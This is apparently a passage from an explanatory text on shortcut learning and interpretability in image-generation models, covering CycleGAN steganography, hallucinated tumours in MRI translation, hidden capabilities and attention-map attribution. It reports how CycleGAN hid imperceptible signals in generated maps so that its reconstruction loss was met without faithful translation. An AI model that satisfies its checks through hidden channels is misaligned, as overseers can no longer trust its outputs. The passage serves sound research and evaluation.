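Here x is a photograph and y a map. The loss is low if F turns a photograph into a map and G turns that map back into the same photograph. The hope is that G can restore the photograph only if the map shows the right streets, parks and buildings.

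The photographs reconstructed from generated maps matched the originals suspiciously well. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed only plain grey there, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in exactly the same places. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

To find out where the information was, they first amplified the contrast within each small neighbourhood of the map. Areas that had looked solid turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map lacked after the same treatment. They then added random noise z to generated maps and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

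V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Over 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Nobody would notice such a change in the map. Noise that varied smoothly from one pixel to the next had little effect. The reconstruction therefore depended mostly on faint, fine-grained variation, and much less on the visible streets and blocks. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

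The contrast test shows only that the map contains an extra pattern. Interventions that alter the map but leave G unchanged, such as adding noise or compressing the map, show that G uses the pattern. In another intervention, the researchers edited a tree onto a lawn in the photograph and recorded how the map changed, then did the same with a tree in a different spot. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding such a change to the map of a different place did not always produce a tree, so the signal is not a simple code in which one pattern always stands for "tree".

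A photograph contains more information than a street map, which encourages this behaviour. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees, correspond to the same map, so the visible map alone is not enough to restore the original. The cycle-consistency loss still penalises every missing dot. F and G train together, and the loss falls if F adds faint details to the map that G can use to restore the photograph. The discriminator should reject maps with unusual details, but these were evidently too faint. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that F would not need to put it in the picture.

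The hidden signal differs from a cue such as water in pictures of ducks because it is absent from the training maps and the networks developed it during training. The case still resembles a shortcut, because the model meets its training objective without doing what the objective was meant to ensure. The adapters that copied a smile from a reference photograph had a similar problem, since their training also rewarded exact reproduction. A good reconstruction or a realistic map is therefore poor evidence that the model translates in the intended way.

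Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) later found, in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, that a translation could be wrong even when the reconstruction was perfect. They trained CycleGAN to turn video game frames into maps that mark each type of object with a flat colour. In one frame, the model coloured a car as part building and part tree, but the reconstruction still showed the original car. They also found hidden signals in two other models, UNIT and a version of MUNIT to which they had added a cycle-consistency loss.

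To measure how much the models relied on hidden signals, the researchers replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour found in real maps. This removes faint variation and leaves the visible map almost unchanged. On the video game frames, CycleGAN's reconstruction error rose by 27.4. It rose by only 9.2 for a model given slightly noisy maps during training to destroy any faint signal. The increase was 11.4 with another defence, an extra discriminator that sees a frame next to its reconstruction and has to pick out the generated one.

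Chu and colleagues had hoped that blocking the hidden signal would improve the translations, but it did so only slightly. The overlap between generated and correct maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.157 to 0.167 with noise and to 0.169 with the extra discriminator. A model trained on matched pairs reached 0.337.

Unequal information cannot be the whole explanation, either. Bashkirova and colleagues also used pictures of two computer-generated actors performing the same actions against the same backgrounds, so that each picture had exactly one counterpart. CycleGAN's reconstructions were still sensitive to faint noise, with a score of 6.5. Adding noise during training reduced the score to 1.1. The score for the video game frames was 447. Scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that unequal information makes the problem much worse, even though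 the problem can occur without it.

The findings don't carry over directly to today's text-to-image models, because the denoising loss of a diffusion model doesn't involve a second network that has to restore an input. Where developers do use a cycle-consistency loss, the remedies are simple. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists blurring, compressing and adding noise among the methods that prevent hidden signals.

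### Tumours that appear and disappear

A doctor reading a translated medical scan needs it to be accurate for that particular patient. In Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, the task was to turn one type of brain MRI scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. Both types show the same brain with different contrasts, so a tumour in the FLAIR image should also appear in the T1 image, and a healthy brain should still look healthy.

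The researchers used 1,700 synthetic image slices, half of them with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. For CycleGAN, they kept the share of FLAIR training images with tumours at 50 percent and varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They also trained two kinds of model on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 images, a conditional GAN and a network that minimises the difference between each generated pixel and the correct one. They trained 33 models in total, one for each of the 11 shares with each of the three methods.

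When a larger share of the T1 training images contained tumours, a judge model detected tumours in a larger share of CycleGAN's translations of the same test images. In the example images, a model trained on healthy T1 images removed tumours from the scans of sick patients, and one trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to scans of healthy brains.

This happens because of the discriminator. If no T1 training image shows a tumour, a tumour in a translated image is an easy sign that the image is generated, so the generator lowers its loss by leaving it out. If every T1 training image shows one, a healthy brain is the sign instead. In effect, Cohen and colleagues trained the model on data in which the type of scan was correlated with the presence of a tumour. The type of scan was the intended concept, and the tumour, or its absence, was the cue. The test images broke this correlation,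 so the experiment is good evidence that the generator learned the cue as part of what makes a T1 scan.

The cycle-consistency loss should have prevented this, because the reverse generator has to restore the original scan, including any tumour. But a translated image can look healthy and still contain a hidden signal, with enough faint detail for the reverse generator to reconstruct the tumour. Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility and cite the work on maps, but they did not look for such a signal in their scans.

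The other methods had milder problems. The judge's classifications changed less for the conditional GAN, though its pixel errors varied with the share of tumours. The network trained on pixel differences was the most consistent, but it failed to translate tumours when its training images contained none. When trained only on images with tumours, it could still translate healthy brains, probably because those images also contain a lot of healthy tissue. Only CycleGAN was trained on FLAIR and T1 images with different shares of tumours, so the results don't show how much of its greater tendency to add and remove tumours came from the method and how much from that mismatch.

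The judge was right only about 80 percent of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the same judge assessed all 33 models, so its errors alone can hardly explain a steady rise. It may even have missed part of the effect, because in some examples that it classified correctly for every model, the tumour visibly shrank or grew with the share in the training data.

An observer could easily mistake this failure for success. If 70 percent of a model's T1 training images show tumours, and 70 percent of its translations do too, the rates match. That would be ideal for a generator that takes no input. For a translator, it means that some patients' translated images show tumours the patients don't have, though each image may look flawless.

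Wu and colleagues confirmed the problem on a newer collection of brain scans. They translated in the other direction, from T1 to FLAIR. The T1 training images showed only healthy brains, while 60 percent of the FLAIR training images showed tumours. None of the 335 test scans showed a tumour, so any tumour in the output was false. The researchers used an existing tumour detector to count the pixels in these false tumours. The table compares CycleGAN with SRUNIT, another translation method, and StegoGAN, the researchers' own. Lower is better in both columns.

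| Method | FID | False tumour pixels per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 89.8 | 21.9 |
| SRUNIT | 58.9 | 15.1 |
| StegoGAN | 58.5 | 1.1 |

SRUNIT and StegoGAN had almost the same FID, a standard measure of image quality, but SRUNIT produced nearly 14 times as many false tumour pixels. FID therefore did not reflect the difference that matters to a patient.

StegoGAN uses the hidden signal. When the model translates a FLAIR image with a tumour into T1 and back, a small extra network picks out the information that has no counterpart in the T1 training images. The model passes this information directly to the reverse generator rather than through faint details in the picture. During training, the generator that makes FLAIR images can then take tumours from this separate source, so training pushes it less towards inventing them. After training, users run this generator without that source.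 Wu and colleagues also turned aerial photographs without motorways into maps, while varying how many of the training maps showed motorways. As that number rose, every other method drew more false motorways, but StegoGAN drew none.

More recent papers describe similar errors in other medical uses of AI. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration show a CT image that an AI model had sharpened from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The sharpened image contained two extra loops of bowel and some plaque-like features, which were evident only by comparison with an image reconstructed from the complete measurements. They also write that errors "must be expected" when a model converts the scan of a patient whose disease was absent from the model's training data.

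*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of false lesions and other false abnormalities in nuclear medicine, which images how the body takes up a radioactive tracer. In one example, a PET image generated from an MRI scan showed too much glucose uptake in a region that matters for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Xia and colleagues warn that even experienced readers may be misled if they have no reference image. Their definition of a hallucination covers only added abnormalities, so it would exclude the removal of tumours, which is half of what Cohen and colleagues found. The examples in both papers show that such errors occur, but not how often.

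Diffusion models need no discriminator, but their training data can have a similar influence. *RODS* (2025), citing earlier work, says that medical diffusion models trained mainly on healthy patients may erase tumours or invent lesions. Even a perfect model could do this. Suppose that a quick low-dose scan cannot distinguish a small tumour from healthy tissue, and that 5 percent of the training patients with such a scan had a tumour. An ideal diffusion model would then draw a tumour in about 5 percent of the images it made from that scan, because its loss rewards this. Each image would look as definite as a complete scan. Granstedt and colleagues point out that no later processing can recover details the device never measured.

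Some evidence is more favourable to generated scans. In *Image Imputation with conditional generative adversarial networks captures clinically relevant imaging features*, radiologists compared CT images filled in by a GAN with the true ones. They rated only 14 percent as dissimilar, and most of the images were more useful than no image. But agreement between the radiologists was poor to moderate, and a rating of overall similarity doesn't show whether a small lesion was added or lost.

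### A wrong picture from a model that can draw the right one

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a wrong picture that a model lacks the concept. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. They specified size and colour as numbers, so no text encoder was involved. A classifier that had labelled every held-out test image correctly identified what the generated pictures showed.

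How fast a model learned a concept depended on its *concept signal*, which is the amount by which the picture changes when the value of the concept changes:

concept signal = | ∂(picture) / ∂(concept) |

The researchers could adjust the strength of the colour and size signals. Pure red and pure blue give a stronger colour signal than greyish red and greyish blue, and a larger difference between the two sizes gives a stronger size signal. The denoising loss adds up errors over all pixels, so learning a concept that affects the picture more reduces the loss more. As expected, the models learned size or colour in fewer training steps when its signal was stronger.

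The concept signal also determined which mistake came first. A request for small blue circles first produced small red ones when size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones when colour did. Early in training, the pictures thus drifted towards the familiar combination that matched the request in the feature with the stronger signal. Later, the drift stopped abruptly and the pictures began to move towards small blue circles.

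Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine size and colour at this turning point, even though the request still failed. They tested this on saved copies of the model from different stages of training, with two interventions:

- They changed the internal vector that the model computes from the request, by adding a component for "blue" and subtracting one for "large".
- They exaggerated the request itself. If blue had been (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in training, as amounts of red, green and blue light, they asked for something like (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

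In all five runs, both interventions produced small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps. With the ordinary request, some runs produced them after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Someone who tested the model with ordinary requests after 7,000 steps would have seen red circles and might have concluded that it could not separate colour from size.

For the exaggerated requests, the researchers tried five strengths and reported the best result, which makes the intervention look more effective. But no strength worked much before 6,000 steps, so reporting the best one cannot explain the sudden success. Guidance, which also strengthens the influence of the request, became effective only after the same point.

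A model that needs an exaggerated request may have learned the combination only partly. It may respond too weakly to "blue" when the circle is small, so the exaggeration compensates. Park and colleagues define a capability as the ability to produce the picture by any method of prompting or intervention, so the model has it by their definition, even though a user who types an ordinary request won't get the picture. Both descriptions are compatible with a shortcut, because at 7,000 steps a request for a small circle also makes the circle red, although the rest of the model can already draw a small blue one.

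In a further experiment to locate the problem, the researchers took the part of the model that processes requests, as it was at the end of training, and inserted it into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, ordinary requests then worked about as early as the interventions had, because the image-making part was ready before the part that interprets requests. In other runs the swap did not help, so this explanation covers only some of the failures.

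The results were less complete for photographs of faces than for the circles, which are a very simple case. Park and colleagues trained models on CelebA with one combination of features left out. When they left out women with hats, ordinary requests for them still failed after 2 million steps, but changing the internal vector began to produce them after about 500,000. When they left out smiling women, requests for them first produced women who were not smiling. Later pictures came closer to showing smiling women, but the model had not fully learned the combination by the end of training.

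These results affect how to read the planted correlations of Gaudi and colleagues. Their model, trained without any smiling men, drew one in only 2.51 percent of attempts. That score covers only ordinary requests, so an intervention might have produced more smiling men. Similar caution applies to the clock tests, in which MAI Image 2.5, a released model, set the hands correctly only when it also received a drawing.

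### When the caption leaves out the colour

In the experiments with circles, every request stated both size and colour, but captions on the web are less complete. Strawberries are usually red, so few people write "red strawberry" in a caption. Park and colleagues show a released model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. They imitated this with red circles, blue circles and red triangles, removing the word "red" from some of the requests paired with the triangles, and then asked for a blue triangle.

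The model always trained on the same kind of pictures, in which every triangle was red, and only the captions differed. When the captions named every colour, the model learned to draw blue triangles. The more often the captions left out "red", the longer this took. As the share of incomplete captions rose, the triangles turned from blue to purple, and when "red" was always missing they came out red. So the correlation between triangles and red in the pictures was not enough to produce the shortcut. The model learned to treat "triangle" as "red triangle" only when captions were incomplete.

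Here, too, a wrong picture did not prove that the model lacked the concept. With "red" removed from half of the triangle requests, ordinary requests for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, but exaggerated requests reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

A later theoretical study derived the order of learning from a much simpler task. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, trained networks to return their input unchanged. Each concept corresponds to a cluster of points along its own axis, at a distance μ from the origin and with a spread σ. The distance stands for the concept signal and the spread for the diversity of the examples. The test point combines all the concepts, just as a small blue circle combines two. For a network with a single linear layer and s concepts,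 their loss implies that the error for each concept shrinks in proportion to

e^(−a·t), where a = σ² + μ²/s

and t is the training time. With two concepts at distances 1 and 2 and a spread of 0.05, a is about 0.5 for one and 2.0 for the other, so the network learns the stronger concept about four times as fast. The formula also adds something to the earlier account, because more varied examples speed up learning even if the signal stays the same.

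In networks with more layers, the output sometimes moved towards the correct combination, then turned towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and finally came back. Yang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a diffusion model, whose accuracy on unseen combinations rose, fell and rose again. A single test during training could therefore happen when the model is doing worse than it did earlier.

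The two studies share four authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The second study's theory explains the order in which models learn concepts and the temporary drift towards familiar combinations. The claim that a model can have a capability before ordinary prompts reveal it still depends on the interventions. Park and colleagues' only evidence from large models is a small demonstration in which exaggerated prompts helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 with unusual combinations.

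## Attribution to words: what attention maps show

Suppose a generator adds a moon to its picture of "a howling wolf". The picture doesn't show whether the moon came from the word "howling", from "wolf" or from the starting noise. Cross-attention maps record how strongly each region of the image drew on each word. The maps locate objects fairly well, but a strong connection between a word and a region doesn't establish that the region would look different without the word.

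### From weights to a map

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes an image-editing method that already displayed attention maps for single words. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) turned such maps into a general attribution method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM).

At a cross-attention layer, the model computes a vector called a query for each region p of the unfinished image. For each word w in the prompt, it computes two more vectors, a key and a value. The weight of the word at that region depends on how well the query q matches the key k:

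A(p, w) = exp(q_p · k_w / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_p · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over all the words in the prompt. This operation, the softmax, makes the weights at each region positive and makes them add up to 1. Suppose that at the edge of a pond the scores inside the exponentials are 2 for "duck", 1 for "pond" and 0 for the only other word. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses them to mix the values v, and passes the result to the region:

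output(p) = Σ_w A(p, w) · v_w

The model repeats this in several parallel copies called heads, in many layers, and at every denoising step. DAAM enlarges all the maps for a word to the size of the picture and adds them up:

D_w(x, y) = Σ_steps Σ_layers Σ_heads Ã_w(x, y)

where Ã is an enlarged map. To get a clear outline, the program keeps only the pixels whose total reaches a chosen share τ of the word's own maximum.

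This calculation limits what a map can show. The weights at each region must add up to 1, so the words share that total even at a region that matches none of them well. The map also leaves out the values, so a word can have a high weight at a region and contribute little to it. Because the cut-off depends on each word's own maximum, a word with low weights everywhere still gets a highlighted area.

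Adding up the maps from all steps hides when a region drew on a word, so *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that compares words step by step. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), maps from the early steps don't yet locate objects accurately because the layout is still forming. But backgrounds appear in those steps, as the night sky did in the picture of the wolf and the bat. Attention heads also differ, and *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes how to find the ones that respond most to a given concept.

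### How Tang and colleagues tested the maps

Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions of ordinary photographs, and 100 more after randomly swapping the nouns between captions. They outlined every object by hand and compared the outlines with DAAM's. Their score was the area that both outlines covered, as a percentage of the area that at least one covered.

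With τ at 0.4, DAAM scored 60.7 on the ordinary captions and 58.3 on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture as the object would have scored 21.1 and 19.3. CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects from a description, reached 71.6 and 70.9. DAAM was never trained for this task, so its maps contain information about where objects are.

Words such as "running" have no obvious outline, so the researchers also asked people to rate maps for 2,800 word-prompt pairs. Excluding words that raters found too abstract, they rated the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

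Maps score well on these tests when they match a person's idea of where a word belongs. A map that correctly revealed a shortcut would score badly, because it would highlight water for "duck" or a moon for "howling", which lie outside the expected outline. A high score is therefore good evidence that DAAM can locate a duck, but it doesn't show whether attention outside the duck is an error in the map or a real influence of the word.

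### Words that share a region

DAAM's most relevant findings for shortcuts concern words whose maps overlap. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects. About half of the prompts named objects of the same kind, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and the rest named unrelated objects, such as a cake and a bus. Both objects appeared in 52 percent of the pictures for similar pairs and 61 percent for unrelated pairs. The maps of the two words overlapped by 46.7 percent for similar pairs and 22.9 percent for unrelated pairs. At most 36 percent of the pictures were correct when the overlap was high, compared with more than 70 percent when it was low.

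The researchers interpret this as entanglement, meaning that the model mixes up the two concepts. But the overlap could also result from the error. If a picture contains one giraffe and no zebra, there is only one animal for both words' maps to highlight, so the maps will probably overlap whatever caused the zebra to go missing.

Their evidence on adjectives is stronger because it includes an intervention. In a separate set of 1,000 pictures, an adjective's map covered on average 78 percent of its noun's map, while 38 percent of the adjective's map lay outside the noun's. The researchers then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", reusing the cross-attention maps from the original prompt to keep the layout the same. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey in one picture and wooden in the other. In another example,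 changing the colour of a car also changed the colour of the street.

In these pictures the adjective evidently affected the background, as its map had suggested. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, and Tang and colleagues note that a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) reports that probes could recognise colours and animals from cross-attention maps alone. Reusing a map to keep the layout fixed may therefore carry over information about the original word, which would tend to hide the effect of replacing it.

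### The moon, the flames and the dart

*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts*, which tested models on prompts such as a butterfly in a beehive, also uses attention maps to explain why such prompts fail. In a picture of a howling wolf, the map for the word "howling" highlights the wolf's mouth and the moon. The map for "dragon" highlights flames, although the prompt doesn't mention fire. The researchers conclude that these words carry associations beyond their literal meaning. They report that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces a background of water.

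The maps fit that conclusion, but the softmax allows a different explanation. "A howling wolf" doesn't contain the word "moon", so the region with the moon has to divide its attention among the words in the prompt. If "howling" matches that region slightly better than "wolf" does, the map for "howling" will highlight the moon, even if the moon came from "wolf" or from the starting noise.

*Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023) gives an example of such a match. In a picture of a bird, the word "bottle" attended strongly to the bird's neck. When the researchers pasted a real bottle into the picture, the word attended mostly to the bottle. The first map is therefore not evidence that the word "bottle" produced the neck.

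The prompt "a woman writing with a dart" produced a woman writing with a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" attended to the area around her hand, so the researchers compared them in a *log-ratio map*. In the notation used above, such a map shows

log( A(p, "writing") / A(p, "dart") )

for each region p. The result is zero where both words have the same weight, positive where "writing" has more, and negative where "dart" has more. If the weights at the hand were 0.30 and 0.10, the natural logarithm of their ratio would be about 1.1. In the published map, red marks the regions where "writing" is stronger, and the hand is red. The researchers conclude that "writing" suppressed the influence of "dart".

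A log-ratio map compares words only with each other. Weights of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 1.1, though both words would then have very little weight in the region. The direction of cause is again uncertain, because once the picture contains a pen, that region probably resembles "writing" more than "dart". *D-Fusion* similarly reports that when a picture lacks the cat its prompt requested, the map for "cat" has no clearly highlighted area. Weak attention to "dart" could therefore result from the missing dart. A map from before the pen was recognisable would be better evidence of competition between the words.

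### Splitting information between two words

Dewan, Zawar and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, measure a word's effect on the model's predictions instead of its attention weights. They start with the information that a prompt y provides about a pixel x:

i(y; x) = log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E ‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα

Here x_α is the picture with noise added, α sets the noise level, and ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise, with or without the prompt. If adding the prompt doesn't change the prediction at a pixel, the prompt provides no information about that pixel. The second equality assumes that the model predicts noise perfectly. This measure is closer to a test of influence than attention is, because it compares the model's output with and without the prompt.

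For two words, the researchers split the information into four parts:

i(y₁, y₂; x) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

The *redundancy* r is information that both words carry, and the *uniqueness* values u₁ and u₂ are information that only one of them carries. The *synergy* s is information that the words carry only in combination. For example, "bat" in "He swung a baseball bat" could mean an animal. Dewan and colleagues found high synergy between "bat" and "baseball", and less between "bat" and words such as "He". The model evidently used "baseball" to choose the right meaning. In prompts about a mole among coworkers, synergy was low and the model drew the animal.

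Researchers looked for bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by pairing 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and computing the redundancy between the occupation and the gender word, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
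| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The differences mostly follow familiar stereotypes. Redundancy with "Black" averaged 0.133, compared with 0.233 to 0.255 for "Asian", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". Dewan and colleagues conclude that, on average across occupations, the model is less likely to generate women or Black people. But every prompt in this test named a gender or an ethnicity, so the figures don't measure how often a prompt such as "a doctor" produces a man, which Seshadri and colleagues counted directly.

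The definition of redundancy is a further difficulty:

r = min( −log p(y₁), −log p(y₂) ) − min( −log p(y₁ | x), −log p(y₂ | x) )

The probabilities p(y₁) and p(y₂) come from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, so a measure of bias in Stable Diffusion partly depends on the probabilities BERT assigns to "male" and "female". If BERT gave both words the same probability, the formula would reduce to the larger of i(y₁; x) and i(y₂; x). In that case, if "doctor" carried 3 units of information about a pixel and "male" carried none, the redundancy would be 3, even though the words share no information. High redundancy is therefore a reason to check a pair of words, but weaker evidence that the model treats one as implying the other.

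Dewan and colleagues checked some pairs by removing a word. One prompt contained "laptop" and "mouse", and redundancy was high in the region of the mouse. Removing "mouse" barely changed the picture, but removing "laptop" changed it drastically. DAAM's map for "mouse" was strongly highlighted, which would have suggested that the word was important. The same happened with "cow" in a picture of a giraffe. These examples show that a word can receive a lot of attention without being needed. The laptop picture may also contain an association like the one between howling and the moon, if the rest of the prompt was enough to produce a mouse.

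### When words and regions attend to each other

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, image regions attend to the words, but the words' vectors stay the same from layer to layer. Newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are *diffusion transformers* with joint attention, which puts words and image regions into a single list where every item can attend to every other. After the first layer, the vector for "duck" may already contain information from the image, so a region that attends to it isn't necessarily using information from the original word.

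Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, developed a way to get sharper maps from these models. The user lists some concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "sun", which don't have to appear in the prompt. At each layer, the vectors for these concepts read from the image and from each other, but the image can't read from them, so they don't affect the picture. The program then compares the output of the attention layer for each region, o_x, with the output for each concept, o_c:

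map = softmax(o_x · o_c)

and averages the maps over several layers.

To test the method, they added noise to real photographs, ran them through Flux and compared the maps with existing outlines. They measured overlap the same way Tang and colleagues did.

| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one type of object | Pascal VOC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
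| Plain cross-attention | Flux | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

ConceptAttention located objects much better, especially in photographs that could contain several types. For shortcuts, its main advantage is that a researcher can locate a moon even if the prompt doesn't mention one. But the concept "moon" has no effect on the picture, so its map can't show which word in the prompt produced the moon. ConceptAttention does much the same job as a separate program that finds moons in finished pictures, but it uses the generator's own representation.

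Two studies from 2026 tested whether diffusion transformers depend on what they attend to strongly. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 3. At each denoising step, they found the position that received the most attention in each head and blocked all attention to it, keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. Over 553 prompts, doing this in one middle layer lowered a standard measure of how well pictures fit their prompts by 0.0005, which was not statistically significant. It changed the pictures' appearance about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions did.

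Wu and Summa conclude that the amount of attention doesn't reliably predict what a model needs to match its prompt. However, their measure would miss the effect that matters most for shortcuts. A howling wolf fits the prompt "a howling wolf" equally well with or without a moon, so the score could stay the same even if the intervention removed every moon.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a language model designed for chat. The program wraps each prompt in a template, and five of the template's tokens, such as one that marks the end of the user's turn, remain in the text that image regions can attend to. On short prompts, these five tokens received 76 percent of the attention from image regions to text. On prompts about ten times as long, they received 29 percent, but each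 still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token.

The markers carried little meaning at first. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts barely changed the pictures, with a median similarity of 0.99 between old and new. But inside the model, the markers came to carry the object's identity. The image took in information from the prompt in the first layer, the markers picked up the object's identity from the image in the second, and later layers read it from the markers. A region in a later layer could therefore use information about a duck while giving almost no attention to the word "duck", and a map of that word would not show the connection.

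A word map can also show attention that has little effect on the image. The researchers ranked the heads by how much attention they paid to the prompt's own words, then switched off the top quarter during the late denoising steps. Accuracy on a benchmark of simple prompts fell by only 1.4 points, so the heads that would contribute most to a word map were mostly unnecessary at that stage. Late steps mainly refine details, and the same heads may still matter earlier, when the background takes shape.

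### Removing the word

Even a perfect record of attention would miss the mixing of words that happens in the text encoder, before the image model receives them. *Follow the Flow* (2025) found that meaning flowed from one item in a prompt to another in 11 percent of cases. In a prompt with "table", the vector for "pool" represented a pool table, while in a prompt with "chair" it represented a swimming pool. An attention map for "pool" would highlight the pool table without showing that "table" caused the error. Similarly, the vector for "wolf" in "a howling wolf" may already contain some of the meaning of "howling".

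A more direct test is to remove or replace the word and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. For the moon, an experimenter could generate 100 pictures from "a howling wolf" and 100 from "a wolf", using the same 100 noise patterns for both, and count the pictures that contain a moon. If 70 did with "howling" and 20 did without it, the word would be responsible for a net increase of 50. This comparison covers every route by which the word can affect the picture, including the text encoder.

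One pair of pictures isn't enough to show that "howling" produces the moon, since the moon could also disappear because the whole composition shifted. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to the input produced significantly different images, which was one of their reasons for using attention instead. Replacing "howling" with an unrelated word such as "yawning" would show how often the moon disappears after any similar word change.

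If the moon stays when "howling" is removed, that doesn't prove the word had no influence, either. Either "howling" or "wolf" alone might be enough to produce a moon, so removing only one would change little. The experimenter would then have to test each word without the other, for example with "a howling dog".

Blocking attention to "howling" only in the region of the moon, with the prompt unchanged, would test the connection the map shows. If the moon disappeared when the word was removed but not when attention to it was blocked, the word's influence probably reached the image by another route, such as the vector for "wolf" or the markers in Qwen-Image.

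These tests can show that a word brings a cue with it, but identifying a shortcut would also require a prompt that separates the word from the cue, such as "a howling wolf at midday".

### Cues that nobody suspects

All of these checks begin with a suspicion about a particular word and cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can also reveal cues that the user doesn't suspect. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some of the training data, they planted a cue for one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then confirmed by intervention that some models relied on the cue and others did not.

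Heatmaps highlighted a visible cue both in models that used it and in models that didn't. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring a perfect match as 1. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. All four methods had trouble with the blurred background.

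In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a cue, so lower ratings are better.

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
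| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but without a warning the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only people who had a warning and saw scores for named concepts tended to reject the faulty models. Those scores come from a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "tag". Somebody has to think of the concept first. The same is true of ConceptAttention, which locates only the concepts the user lists.

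Tang and colleagues, Dewan and colleagues, and Helbling and colleagues did not run a comparable test on generators, with a planted cue and users who don't know about it. Some cues might be easier to find in a generator, because anyone can see an unrequested moon in the picture. But a pond behind a duck looks so natural that few people would think to check it. The faint compression traces that Stable Diffusion appears to reproduce are invisible, so no one would notice them on a map of any word.

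## Probing for the intended concept inside the model

Researchers train probes on a model's internal activations to study what information it holds about each region of a picture. An attention map shows only which regions draw on which words. Suppose a generator draws a hen when the prompt asks for a duck on land. The model may have no information about ducks that is separate from water, or it may have that information and not use it. The wrong picture doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the experiments with small blue circles showed that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

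### How a linear probe works

At each layer and denoising step, a diffusion model represents every region of the unfinished picture as a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate(p) = w · a(p)

Here a(p) is the list for region p, and w is the list of weights, which is the same for every region. Researchers train the weights on pictures with known answers, leaving the generator unchanged, and then test the probe on other pictures. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if the estimates are accurate, the generator must already represent the property in a fairly direct form. A more complex probe could compute part of the property itself.

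*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) uses linear probes to test whether Stable Diffusion v1 represents the depth of the scenes it draws, although it learned from pictures without depth measurements. The probes test whether the model represents which pixels belong to the main object rather than the background, and how near each pixel is to the viewer.

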